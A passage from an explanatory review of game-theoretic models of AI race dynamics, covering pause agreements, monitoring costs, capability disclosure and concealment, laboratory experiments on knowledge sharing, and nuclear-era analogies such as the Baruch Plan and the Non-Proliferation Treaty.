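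Both countries stop their research during the pause, but they keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore takes less time to reach the frozen frontier.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost |
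|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the window is shorter than 6.89 months, and both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, even though the visible gap has not changed. Inspectors who need ten months to find a breakout are quick enough at the start of the pause, but by month 12 they would be more than a month too late.

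For comparison, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American-Chinese agreement, called Plan A, includes a pause of five years. Several changes to the example would move the end date:

- Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the deal going until month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting.
- A two-month delay in restarting brings the end forward to month 10.9. So does computing power that doubles every three months.
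- If the agreement also commits the laggard to match the leader's safety research, the pause becomes safer and worth more to both, and the deal lasts until month 25.5.

None of these dates is a forecast, because the payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented. The result also depends on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. In the simulations behind the game, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, twice the risk assumed in the payoffs. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather let the laggard advance than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the deal then works only until month 10.4.

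The game also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in the simulations the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Gan acknowledges that a breakout therefore matters only if the temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the laggard could use it before either side reaches the final technology. If all that matters is who finishes first, the laggard has much less reason to cheat than the payoffs imply.

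The monitoring cost covers only resources, but inspections can also make a country less secure. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country to attack. The game also leaves out false alarms, which could end a pause that both sides were keeping.

### Why near-equals need more monitoring

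A laggard that relies less on diffusion catches up sooner, which shortens the response window. In the table, the laggard is still six months behind but has more research capacity of its own. The last column shows when the two countries would stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring.

| Share of the laggard's progress from diffusion | Its research capacity relative to the leader's | Window at the start (months) | Deal lasts until |
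|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 | Never starts |
| None | 1.00 | 4.4 | Never starts |

Deterring the last of these laggards takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the first. A pause with the last laggard could begin only if monitoring cost at least 36 percent less, or if that laggard were at least 11.6 months behind.

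If the two countries are level, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately, so Gan instead defines the response window by how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress a country makes in the first 12 months at full speed, a pause can last until month 12.4. If six months of progress is enough, no pause can start.

A wider gap therefore helps a pause because it gives the leader more time to respond. But it may also tempt the laggard to cheat, because a laggard with poor prospects in an open race has less to gain from a pause that preserves its position. In the main example, the countries would split control equally after an open race. If the laggard's share falls to 45 percent, the window must be at least 8.9 months, and the deal ends in month 10.8. At 40 percent, the deal ends in month 2.9. By the same formula, a 35 percent share would require a window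 of 13.5 months, which is longer than the window available even at the start.

Gan varies the gap and the shares separately, so the model doesn't show which effect is stronger. But an equal share seems generous for a laggard whose own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace. In that respect, month 18.9 is probably too optimistic.

### Models that rivals see only after a lag

AI companies often use a new model internally before they release it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines whether firms would still hold back if rivals saw each new model only after a fixed lag. As in the paper's main setup, firms can hold back by moving at a safe speed, one at which safety research keeps up. A firm that secretly switches to full speed gains a lead equal to the lag multiplied by the difference between the two speeds. Its rival then starts racing too but can't close the gap.

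The effect of the lag depends on where the effective hazard lies relative to the main model's two cutoffs:

- Below the lower cutoff, the firms race even if the lag is very short.
- Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.
- Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival races.

In the earlier example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is constant above the safety threshold, the paper's formula gives a longest tolerable lag of 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, 0.20 at 0.7, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.61 at 0.9. Profits at the safe speed grow by 65 percent in one unit of time. With a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, a firm that cheats earns about two and a half times as much as its rival by the time the rival sees the new model.

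The analysis assumes that a hidden AI model brings neither profit nor danger until its release. But a real developer can use such a model to speed up its research, which would make cheating more attractive and shorten the tolerable lag. The paper suggests that firms could shorten the actual lag by letting embedded evaluators, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, track internal progress.

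Faster detection isn't always better, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, because a firm that stops is exposed for too long before its rival follows. Faster detection shortens this exposure, but it also means each firm loses less by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped. When trust is at an intermediate level, faster detection can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, though further improvement restores it.

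### When rivals don't know the gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues ask how the danger changes when states learn about each other's capabilities. Their model uses the same payoffs and scores (capability minus safety level) as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. It adds luck by using a logistic curve to convert the difference in scores into each state's chance of winning.

Decisiveness matters because it determines how much a state gains by cutting safety. Suppose two states know they are level. If one cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by a quarter of that amount times decisiveness. Winning instead of losing is worth enmity times safety. The cut also makes its own technology more dangerous, but this matters only in the half of cases in which it wins. The gain and the cost balance when:

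safety = 2 / (decisiveness × enmity), up to a maximum of 1

With enmity at 0.9, level rivals choose a safety level of 0.44 if decisiveness is 5 and 0.22 if it is 10. The same comparison for a leader and a laggard gives the rest of this table:

| Gap | Safety of leader and laggard, decisiveness 5 | Chance of disaster | Safety of leader and laggard, decisiveness 10 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
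| 0 | 0.44, 0.44 | 56% | 0.22, 0.22 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.52, 0.39 | 53% | 0.31, 0.18 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.69, 0.36 | 41% | 0.53, 0.18 | 53% |
| 1.0 | 1.00, 0.34 | 10% | 0.99, 0.21 | 9% |

A wide gap makes the race safer mainly because the leader can be careful and still probably win. The laggard remains reckless but seldom wins. Greater decisiveness raises the danger at every gap except the widest, where it slightly lowers it by making the reckless laggard less likely to win.

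These figures apply when both states know both capabilities. If each knows only its own, it must choose one safety level for the whole range of rivals it might face. Revealing the gap therefore lowers the risk if the rivals are far apart in capability and raises it if they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, so 26 percent of pairs are within 0.2 of each other and 43 percent are more than 0.5 apart.

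In this simulation, public information is on average safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous when decisiveness is above that. Rivals who know they are close respond strongly to decisiveness, because a small cut in safety could decide the race. States that know only their own capability respond less, because they expect a typical gap to be too wide for a small cut to matter.

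The risk is lowest when a state doesn't know even its own capability. It is then about 1 percent at a decisiveness of 5 and 12 percent at 10. Such a state can't tell whether cutting safety would help, since it might already be far ahead or hopelessly behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this case as a lower bound on what states know, because real governments have some idea of their own capability.

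Decisiveness tends to rise as a technology nears completion, which suggests that openness about capabilities is safer early in a race than late.

The Cold War offers a loose illustration. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States built up quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information about the gap might have slowed the race.

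Sputnik had the opposite effect. The launch in October 1957 showed the Americans that the Soviet satellite programme was ahead of theirs, though only by four months. President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, then sped up the American programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit the model. Both show governments spending more and hurrying, which isn't quite the same as cutting safety.

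### Why racers hide their progress

Emery-Xu and colleagues take what each state knows as given, but racers can often choose what to reveal. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study a firm that has found a faster way to develop a product. The firm can patent the method and license it to its rival, or keep it secret.

Suppose that, on average, finding the faster method takes two years, finishing the product with it takes another year, and finishing with the old method takes four and a half years. A rival that knows the firm already has the faster method should stop looking for it and use the old one, which gives the rival an 18.2 percent chance of winning. A rival that doesn't know keeps looking and has a 16.7 percent chance.

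Disclosure thus raises the rival's no-deal payoff by about 1.5 percent of the prize, and the firm has to accept a correspondingly lower licence fee. In return, sharing the method shortens the race and saves about 0.65 of a year's research spending. The firm gains more from secrecy if:

0.015 × prize > 0.65 × yearly research cost

This holds if the prize is worth more than about 43 years of research. A larger prize increases the loss from informing the rival but not the saving, so high stakes favour concealment.

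The calculation assumes that the firm could keep using its method even if the rival later patented it, which the law calls a prior-use defence. In this example, if the defence would succeed less than about 86 percent of the time, the firm discloses its discovery however large the prize is, because it might lose the right to use the discovery if it kept it secret. States don't face this risk, since no patent office could stop them from using what they have found. Kim and Poggi expect concealment when the stakes are very high and the discoverer is sure it can keep using its own discoveries.

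Safety warnings can reveal progress too. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders prepare, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model with this ability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this dilemma. A laboratory with evidence of a danger can warn the public, and its rival then decides whether to speed up.

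Suppose 60 percent of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival wants to speed up if it thinks a laboratory that sends a warning is more than 50 percent likely to be advanced. If the rival always sped up after a warning, advanced laboratories would not send one, because they have the most to lose from being chased. The remaining warnings would come from less advanced laboratories, so the rival would have no reason to speed up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after a warning only some of the time.

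Rewarding warnings then also speeds up the race. In one numerical version of the model, raising the benefit of reporting by half increases the share of advanced laboratories that report from 10 to 15 percent, but it also increases the chance that the rival speeds up after each warning from 50 to 75 percent. Half of the reporting laboratories are advanced in both cases, so nobody could detect the faster race by studying the warnings.

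All this applies only if the rival could still catch up. Ding notes that if the lead is insurmountable, news of progress discourages the rival instead, so an advanced laboratory has a reason to announce its progress.

### Disclosure before a negotiation

When two sides disagree about the odds, disclosure can make a deal possible. In the earlier example, a laggard that puts its chance of winning at 35 percent can't reach a deal with a leader that puts it at 20 percent. Reliable evidence about the gap would bring those estimates together. But disclosure also changes what happens if the talks fail, and therefore what each side will accept.

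Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements out of their model, but its payoffs can be used to compare a race and an enforced agreement under which both sides choose full safety. The table makes this comparison when decisiveness is 10 and enmity is 0.9.

| Gap disclosed | Leader: racing | Leader: agreement | Laggard: racing | Laggard: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
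| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

If the sides learn that they are level, failing to agree becomes very dangerous, but both have a strong reason to agree. If they learn that they are far apart, the race becomes much safer. At a gap of 1.0, the laggard would rather race than agree, because cutting safety is its only chance of winning. The leader could easily compensate the laggard, which loses about 0.01 by agreeing, while the leader gains about 0.11.

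Rivals who might be close should therefore arrange monitoring and enforcement before they compare capabilities, because revealing a near tie without an agreement in place leads to the most dangerous race. A leader that knows it is far ahead can safely reveal its lead earlier, but should expect to offer the laggard more than mutual restraint.

A leader with a smaller advantage may refuse to disclose anything because, by Kim and Poggi's reasoning, showing its progress would help the laggard choose a better strategy and demand more. Inspections that both sides have already accepted would remove this obstacle. In Kim and Poggi's model, when research progress is public and the new method can be patented, the first firm to find the method always patents and licenses it, because it has nothing left to hide. That result depends on a licence that a court will enforce, so inspections between states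 would remove the motive for secrecy but would not give either side a reason to keep the deal.

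## Evidence from laboratory races and nuclear bargaining

Few researchers have tested whether the gap between two rivals affects their willingness to make a deal. Two laboratory experiments come close, one on joint ventures in a patent race and one on sharing ideas between unequal partners. In both, people cooperated less readily when their positions were unequal. But neither experiment let a laggard give up its place in the race in return for knowledge, as the technology-sharing pact requires. The nearest evidence on such a trade comes from nuclear diplomacy, where many other factors affected the outcome.

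### Joint ventures during a patent race

In the step-by-step race of Fudenberg and colleagues, the firms can only compete. Silipo (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races*, lets them form a joint venture. The partners share the cost of research, and either can leave in any period.

In *Public Subsidies and Cooperation in R&D Activities*, by Acconcia, Beraldo and colleagues, a firm that makes the discovery alone earns monopoly profits. If both firms make it separately, chance decides which one wins. If they make it together, they share the market, and their profits depend on how hard they then compete.

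Silipo's predictions depend on the gap:

- Firms that start level cooperate at first. They break up in the last stage if they will be serious competitors in the market, but stay together if they can collude there.
- Firms one step apart don't cooperate, unless the race would lose money and cooperation would save a lot of it.
- Firms more than one step apart never cooperate.

The earlier example of a step-by-step race helps explain this pattern. The prize was 20, one step cost 1 and two steps in the same period cost 4. Suppose the firms can also pool their knowledge, take the last step together for a total cost of 1, and split the cost and the prize equally. Each would then gain 9.5.

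| Position, with the leader one step from the end | Gain from racing (leader, laggard) | Total from racing | Total from a joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 6, 6 | 12 | 19 |
| Laggard one step behind | 16, 0 | 16 | 19 |
| Laggard two steps behind | 19, 0 | 19 | 19 |

When the firms are level, both prefer the venture. A leader that is one step ahead would rather race, because it expects 16 from racing and only 9.5 from an equal split of the venture. An uneven split could still satisfy both firms, since the venture earns 3 more in total than racing does. With a gap of two, the laggard quits at once, so racing wastes nothing and no split could make both firms better off.

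With the same numbers, level firms might stop cooperating near the end. Suppose fierce competition cuts the value of a joint discovery from 20 to 10. Each firm would then gain only 4.5 from taking the last step together, but 6 from racing. Three steps from the end, however, a race is worth only 2 to each firm. If they take the first of those steps together and then race, each gains 5.5.

Stafford and Trager reach a different result, that only a middle-sized gap allows a deal, because they make different assumptions about both the race and the deal. In their race, luck and the value of smaller discoveries can keep even a distant laggard competing, and its accidents may hurt the leader. The leader therefore gains something from stopping the laggard whatever the size of the gap, whereas in Silipo's race a distant laggard stops without a deal.

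The deals also divide the prize differently. In a joint venture, the firms are level and share the prize, so the leader gives up its lead and part of the prize. Under the technology-sharing pact, the leader keeps its lead and the laggard must concede the prize. A small gap between two rivals can therefore favour a joint venture but prevent a sharing pact.

Silipo tested the theory in 86 laboratory races, using a high prize for joint discovery to represent weak market competition and a low prize to represent strong competition. Acconcia and colleagues report that when the prize was high, pairs made more joint discoveries and were more likely to cooperate throughout the race. Kassab and Xie report that players who started level were more likely to cooperate at the beginning than those who started apart, and that partnerships broke up as the finish approached.

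Silipo says the results support the theory but are "less clear-cut" than its predictions. The sample is also small for a theory with so many cases, since 86 races divided among two prize levels and both equal and unequal starts average only about 20 per combination. The experiment is therefore better evidence that inequality discourages joint ventures than that cooperation disappears when the gap exceeds one step.

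### When the leader has to share first

Ganglmair and Holcomb (2026) report a larger experiment on knowledge sharing in *When Goliath Shares with David*. In their game, the player with more knowledge has to take the first risk. The experiment included 639 matches among 118 students at the University of Texas at Dallas, who played anonymously and changed partners after each match.

Player A started with more ideas than player B and chose whether to share all of them. If A shared, both players had the same ideas. They then took turns, each with a 90 percent chance of receiving a new idea, which the player could share or keep. The match ended when a player kept an idea or failed to receive one. Players earned money for their ideas and for having more ideas than their partner.

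The expected earnings from sharing in the table are calculated from the payoff formula, assuming that both players share every later idea. A fifth version of the game, in which A had one idea and B had none, served as a baseline.

| Ideas at the start (A, B) | Gap | A's earnings from keeping its ideas | A's expected earnings from sharing | Matches in which A shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1 | $1.00 | $1.50 | 79.6% |
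| 2, 0 | 2 | $1.27 | $1.50 | 79.3% |
| 3, 2 | 1 | $1.20 | $1.58 | 94.7% |
| 3, 0 | 3 | $1.68 | $1.58 | 64.4% |

The theory predicts that A will share at gaps of one and two but not at three, because the lead is then worth more than the exchange. In the experiment, widening the gap from one to two barely changed how often leaders shared, while widening it from one to three reduced sharing by 30 percentage points. Nearly two-thirds of leaders still shared at a gap of three, where the theory predicted that none would. Ganglmair and Holcomb mention a 2017 experiment by Roelofs, Østbye and Heen in which uncompensated leaders also shared more than theory predicted.

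The wide gap mainly discouraged people who were already reluctant to share. With a gap of three, 37 percent of the reluctant players shared, compared with about 90 percent of the others. The strongest predictor of whether A shared was how likely A thought B was to share in return. When A put that likelihood 10 percentage points higher, A was about 5 points more likely to share.

The 30-point drop is less certain than the number of matches suggests, because each version of the game had only one session, with 22 to 24 players in two separate groups. The most cautious test, which treats each group as a single observation, gives p = 0.056, although with so few groups a result below 0.05 was almost impossible. The groups may also have differed in other ways. Of the two versions with a gap of one, sharing was 15 points lower in the version where it brought the larger gain.

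Once A had shared, the initial gap did not predict whether either player later stopped sharing, based on 3,118 decisions in 474 matches. B also responded similarly to the first move whether the gap had been one or three. With 90 percent confidence, the difference was no more than 5.8 percentage points.

But A's first move removes the gap, so the experiment shows only that the gap had little further effect once it was gone. It doesn't show that a partnership can survive lasting inequality, such as the constant gap under the technology-sharing pact.

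Selection may also have hidden an effect of the gap on later defections. Reluctant players were more likely to stop sharing later, and many of them never started when the gap was wide, so the partnerships that did start from a wide gap included more cooperative people. Ganglmair and Holcomb argue that this selection makes their test stricter, but it seems to make a finding of no effect more likely. Their second analysis addresses the problem better. It accounts for each player's general willingness to share, and the gap still made no detectable difference.

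Ganglmair and Holcomb estimate that if every pair had the wide gap, failure to start would waste 16 percent of the possible joint earnings. They suggest pilot projects and staged disclosure, which would reduce what the leader risks at the beginning. They tested neither remedy, though both follow the same logic as sharing older discoveries one at a time.

The experiment supports one half of the middle-gap result, that a leader becomes less willing to share as its lead grows. It couldn't test the other half, that a laggard too close behind the leader will refuse a deal, because B gave up nothing by accepting A's ideas.

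Ganglmair and Holcomb cite Mowery, Oxley and Silverman (1998), who found that real firms form alliances more readily when their technical knowledge overlaps moderately than when it barely overlaps or overlaps almost completely. The usual explanation is that firms with little overlap have nothing to combine, while firms with too much have nothing to learn from each other. This mechanism differs from the one in a race, and overlap doesn't measure which firm is ahead.

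### The Baruch Plan

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan the following month. It had a monopoly on the decisive weapon of the time. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch described the decision as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

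The plan grew out of a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose expert advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan as a framework of safeguards, verification and international oversight. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider it a rare case in which influential people in the leading country seriously thought about giving up a technological monopoly.

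The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, so the American lead turned out to be four years. Nobody in Washington knew this in 1946, and estimates varied widely. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years. President Truman thought it would never succeed, according to War on the Rocks.

Many scientists expected the lead to be much shorter. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that the physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the lead might be six years. Time reports that Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated in March 1946 that several determined countries could repeat the American work in about five years. Groves doubted that Soviet industry could support the project, while many scientists had met leading Soviet physicists before the war and thought them as capable as their own colleagues.

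American intelligence first estimated when the Soviets would have a bomb in October 1946, four months after Baruch presented the plan. According to the CIA, the estimate was between 1950 and 1953, although the analysts had very little evidence. A later report, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a Soviet bomb in the mid- to late 1950s, and only the Air Force got the date right, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010).

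During the war, Americans had made the opposite mistake, believing that the German bomb project was well ahead of their own. Houghton describes how American intelligence discovered in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. Even governments with a strong interest in measuring a gap may not know how large it is or which side is ahead.

A leader that expects a long monopoly has less reason to make concessions. The Soviet government knew more about its own progress than the United States did, so the two sides probably disagreed about the value of continuing the race. Such private information can prevent a deal, but the estimates don't show that it did so here. They also don't show which forecast, if any, influenced the terms Baruch offered.

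The order of the concessions gave the Soviet Union another reason to refuse. According to the forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the plan required intrusive inspections in exchange for a promise that the United States would eventually give up its weapons. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had its bombs. If the United States had then broken its promise, the Soviet Union would have lost time and secrecy.

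Destroying the American bombs wouldn't have removed the knowledge gap either, because American scientists could still have built a bomb sooner than Soviet scientists if the agreement later collapsed. To the Soviets, the plan therefore looked more like a pause that preserved the American lead than a return to equality. They also had a strong alternative to accepting it, since they were three years from building their own bomb.

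The Soviet Union responded within days with its own proposal, the Gromyko Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the negotiations had failed by the end of 1946, and that any one of several causes could have been enough. The two governments had very different expectations and conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. The American government had also given up most of its hope for international control by mid-1946, about when Baruch presented his plan. The leader therefore might not have carried out the deal even if the laggard had accepted it.

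Any account of Soviet motives is tentative because historians have had fewer Soviet sources. The refusal fits the prediction that a close laggard will reject a deal that ends its chance of catching up, but general mistrust would explain it just as well.

The bomb also differs from the decisive technology in race models, because the Soviet Union finished second and still gained a great deal. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack. A laggard therefore had good reason to continue even after losing the race to be first. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI would level off in the same way.

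### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The next major attempt at nuclear control left the leaders' weapons in place for the time being. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-armed states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of their nuclear activities. In return, the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. It also committed the nuclear-armed members to work towards disarmament, without setting a date.

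According to Stafford and Trager, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology, but their original plan did not include a promise to share technology for peaceful uses. Other countries objected to a permanent division between states that were allowed to have the bomb and states that were not. The superpowers began revising their draft in the second half of 1967, and the final version promised "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses.

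Some of the countries that objected could have built weapons themselves. In 1958, American intelligence analysts had estimated that several could do so within a decade. By the late 1960s Sweden had done years of weapons research, West Germany and Japan had the necessary industry and scientists, and India could produce plutonium. Israel is widely believed to have built its first weapons by then.

Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, West Germany in 1969 and Japan in 1970. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and all three now have nuclear weapons. France and China stayed out until 1992, although the treaty allowed them to keep their arsenals. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

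Stafford and Trager interpret the treaty as a middle-gap deal. On their account, the nuclear powers offered civilian technology because several countries were close enough to a bomb to worry them. Most of the others accepted because they were not too close to a bomb and valued help with nuclear energy. Sharing also had a safety benefit, as in the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, also helps countries prevent reactor accidents and protect nuclear material from theft.

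In this interpretation, the leaders made the offer because some laggards were close, and most countries accepted it because they were further behind. But in the model, the same laggard must be close enough to worry the leader and far enough behind to accept. A treaty open to every country can attract those far behind even if no country is in that middle range.

The countries nearest to a weapon are a more direct comparison, and they made different choices. Israel and India were close and stayed out of the treaty, as the model would predict. Sweden, West Germany and Japan could also have built weapons, but they signed. Pakistan was much further behind in 1968 and stayed out, largely because of its rivalry with India. The gap may have mattered in each case, but security concerns and relations with neighbours clearly mattered too.

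The leaders' motive also differed from the one in the model. In Stafford and Trager's main example, the leader shares because it fears that the laggard will overtake it. In 1968 the superpowers already had the bomb, so no other country could beat them to it. They wanted to stop others from getting it at all, so what mattered was how soon each country could build one. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the bomb already existed, and treat this as a simpler version of the race in which the leader has already won.

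### Whether civilian technology bought restraint

Swango, whose 2014 study Stafford and Trager discuss, rejects the idea that the treaty exchanged technology for restraint. Swango argues that in 1968 the United States was not committed to helping countries that renounced nuclear weapons and was willing to help some countries outside the treaty. This weakens the comparison with the technology-sharing pact, because a country that can get the same help without signing has less reason to comply.

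Stafford and Trager reply that other countries' motives also mattered, and that whatever Washington intended, the promise of assistance helped persuade countries that would otherwise have refused to join. Swango also reports that both non-aligned countries and the superpowers' allies demanded something in return for accepting unequal rules. This suggests there was a bargain, but doesn't prove that civilian technology was the decisive part of it, because the same countries had also pressed for disarmament and received a promise of it.

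Nuclear assistance may also have made the problem worse. Separate 2009 studies by the political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Matthew Fuhrmann found that assistance was associated with the spread of nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager cite them as evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons and eventually acquire them. Much of the knowledge needed for nuclear energy is also useful for building a bomb, so sharing it can undermine the deal it was meant to support.

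Comparing countries that received civilian nuclear help with those that didn't can't separate the effect of the help from the reasons for seeking it, because a government that already wants a bomb has an additional reason to ask. Fuhrmann also found that countries which joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, but governments with no interest in weapons lose little by signing, so the treaty may not be the cause.

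Gibbons's 2020 study, also cited by Stafford and Trager, provides the best evidence for the technology bargain. India's 1974 nuclear explosion made the risks of assistance widely known, and most major suppliers then required recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Gibbons finds that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some countries to join the treaty. This partly answers Swango, because countries outside the treaty now stood to lose assistance. But the finding describes how the bargain worked after 1974 and doesn't show that the original signatories accepted it for the same reason.

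Protection by a nuclear-armed ally may also explain restraint. West Germany and Japan relied on the United States to deter attacks, so having their own bomb would have added less to their security than to that of an unprotected country. In a race model, the alliance lowered their stakes, so they might have signed even if the treaty had offered no technology. This explanation fits Sweden less well, since it was neutral and had no formal guarantee.

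Stafford and Trager accept that alliances contributed, and list security guarantees among the benefits countries received. They still consider civilian assistance important, and say it helped persuade Egypt and Ukraine to give up nuclear weapons or the pursuit of them. Testing the two explanations would require comparing countries with similar technical abilities, some with an alliance but no assistance and others with assistance but no alliance.

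The small number of nuclear-armed states is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it may seem. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number could increase greatly within a decade. A United Nations report in 2004 found that at least 40 countries had the industry and science to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice, yet only nine countries have them today. Many capable countries therefore chose not to build them, but we can't tell from these figures how many would have done so without the treaty. Kennedy's forecast may have been too high even if there had been no treaty.

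### The limits of two chosen cases

The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are easy to fit to the middle-gap result because nobody defined "too close" or "far enough behind" before looking at the outcomes. The Soviet Union was three years from a bomb and refused a deal, while countries that were further away accepted one. But if the Soviet Union had accepted the Baruch Plan, an analyst could have called three years a middle gap, and if Sweden had stayed out of the treaty, the analyst could have cited its technical ability as a sign that it was too close.

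The two offers also differed in much more than the size of the gap. Under Baruch's plan, which was aimed mainly at one hostile rival, the leader would eventually give up its weapons. The treaty let five countries keep their weapons indefinitely and was open to allies and neutral states as well as rivals. Any of these differences could explain why the treaty succeeded and Baruch's plan failed.

Stafford and Trager present the treaty as an illustration of how their model could work in practice. It shows that governments will ask for knowledge in exchange for restraint and that leaders will sometimes agree, but not that the size of the gap caused the agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe are similarly cautious about the Baruch Plan, which they describe as a single observation that one large shock might have changed. They recommend studying how decision-makers formed their beliefs and plans instead of relying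 mainly on the outcome.

A stronger historical test would start with a list of every occasion when a leader could have offered such a deal, including those when it offered nothing. Researchers would then estimate each laggard's distance from the technology using only what people knew at the time. Before looking at the results, they would set the range of gaps that should allow a deal. They would also need to record alliances, other rivalries and the terms of each offer. There have been so few nuclear-armed leaders that even a complete list might be too short to separate the effect of the gap from the effects of other factors.
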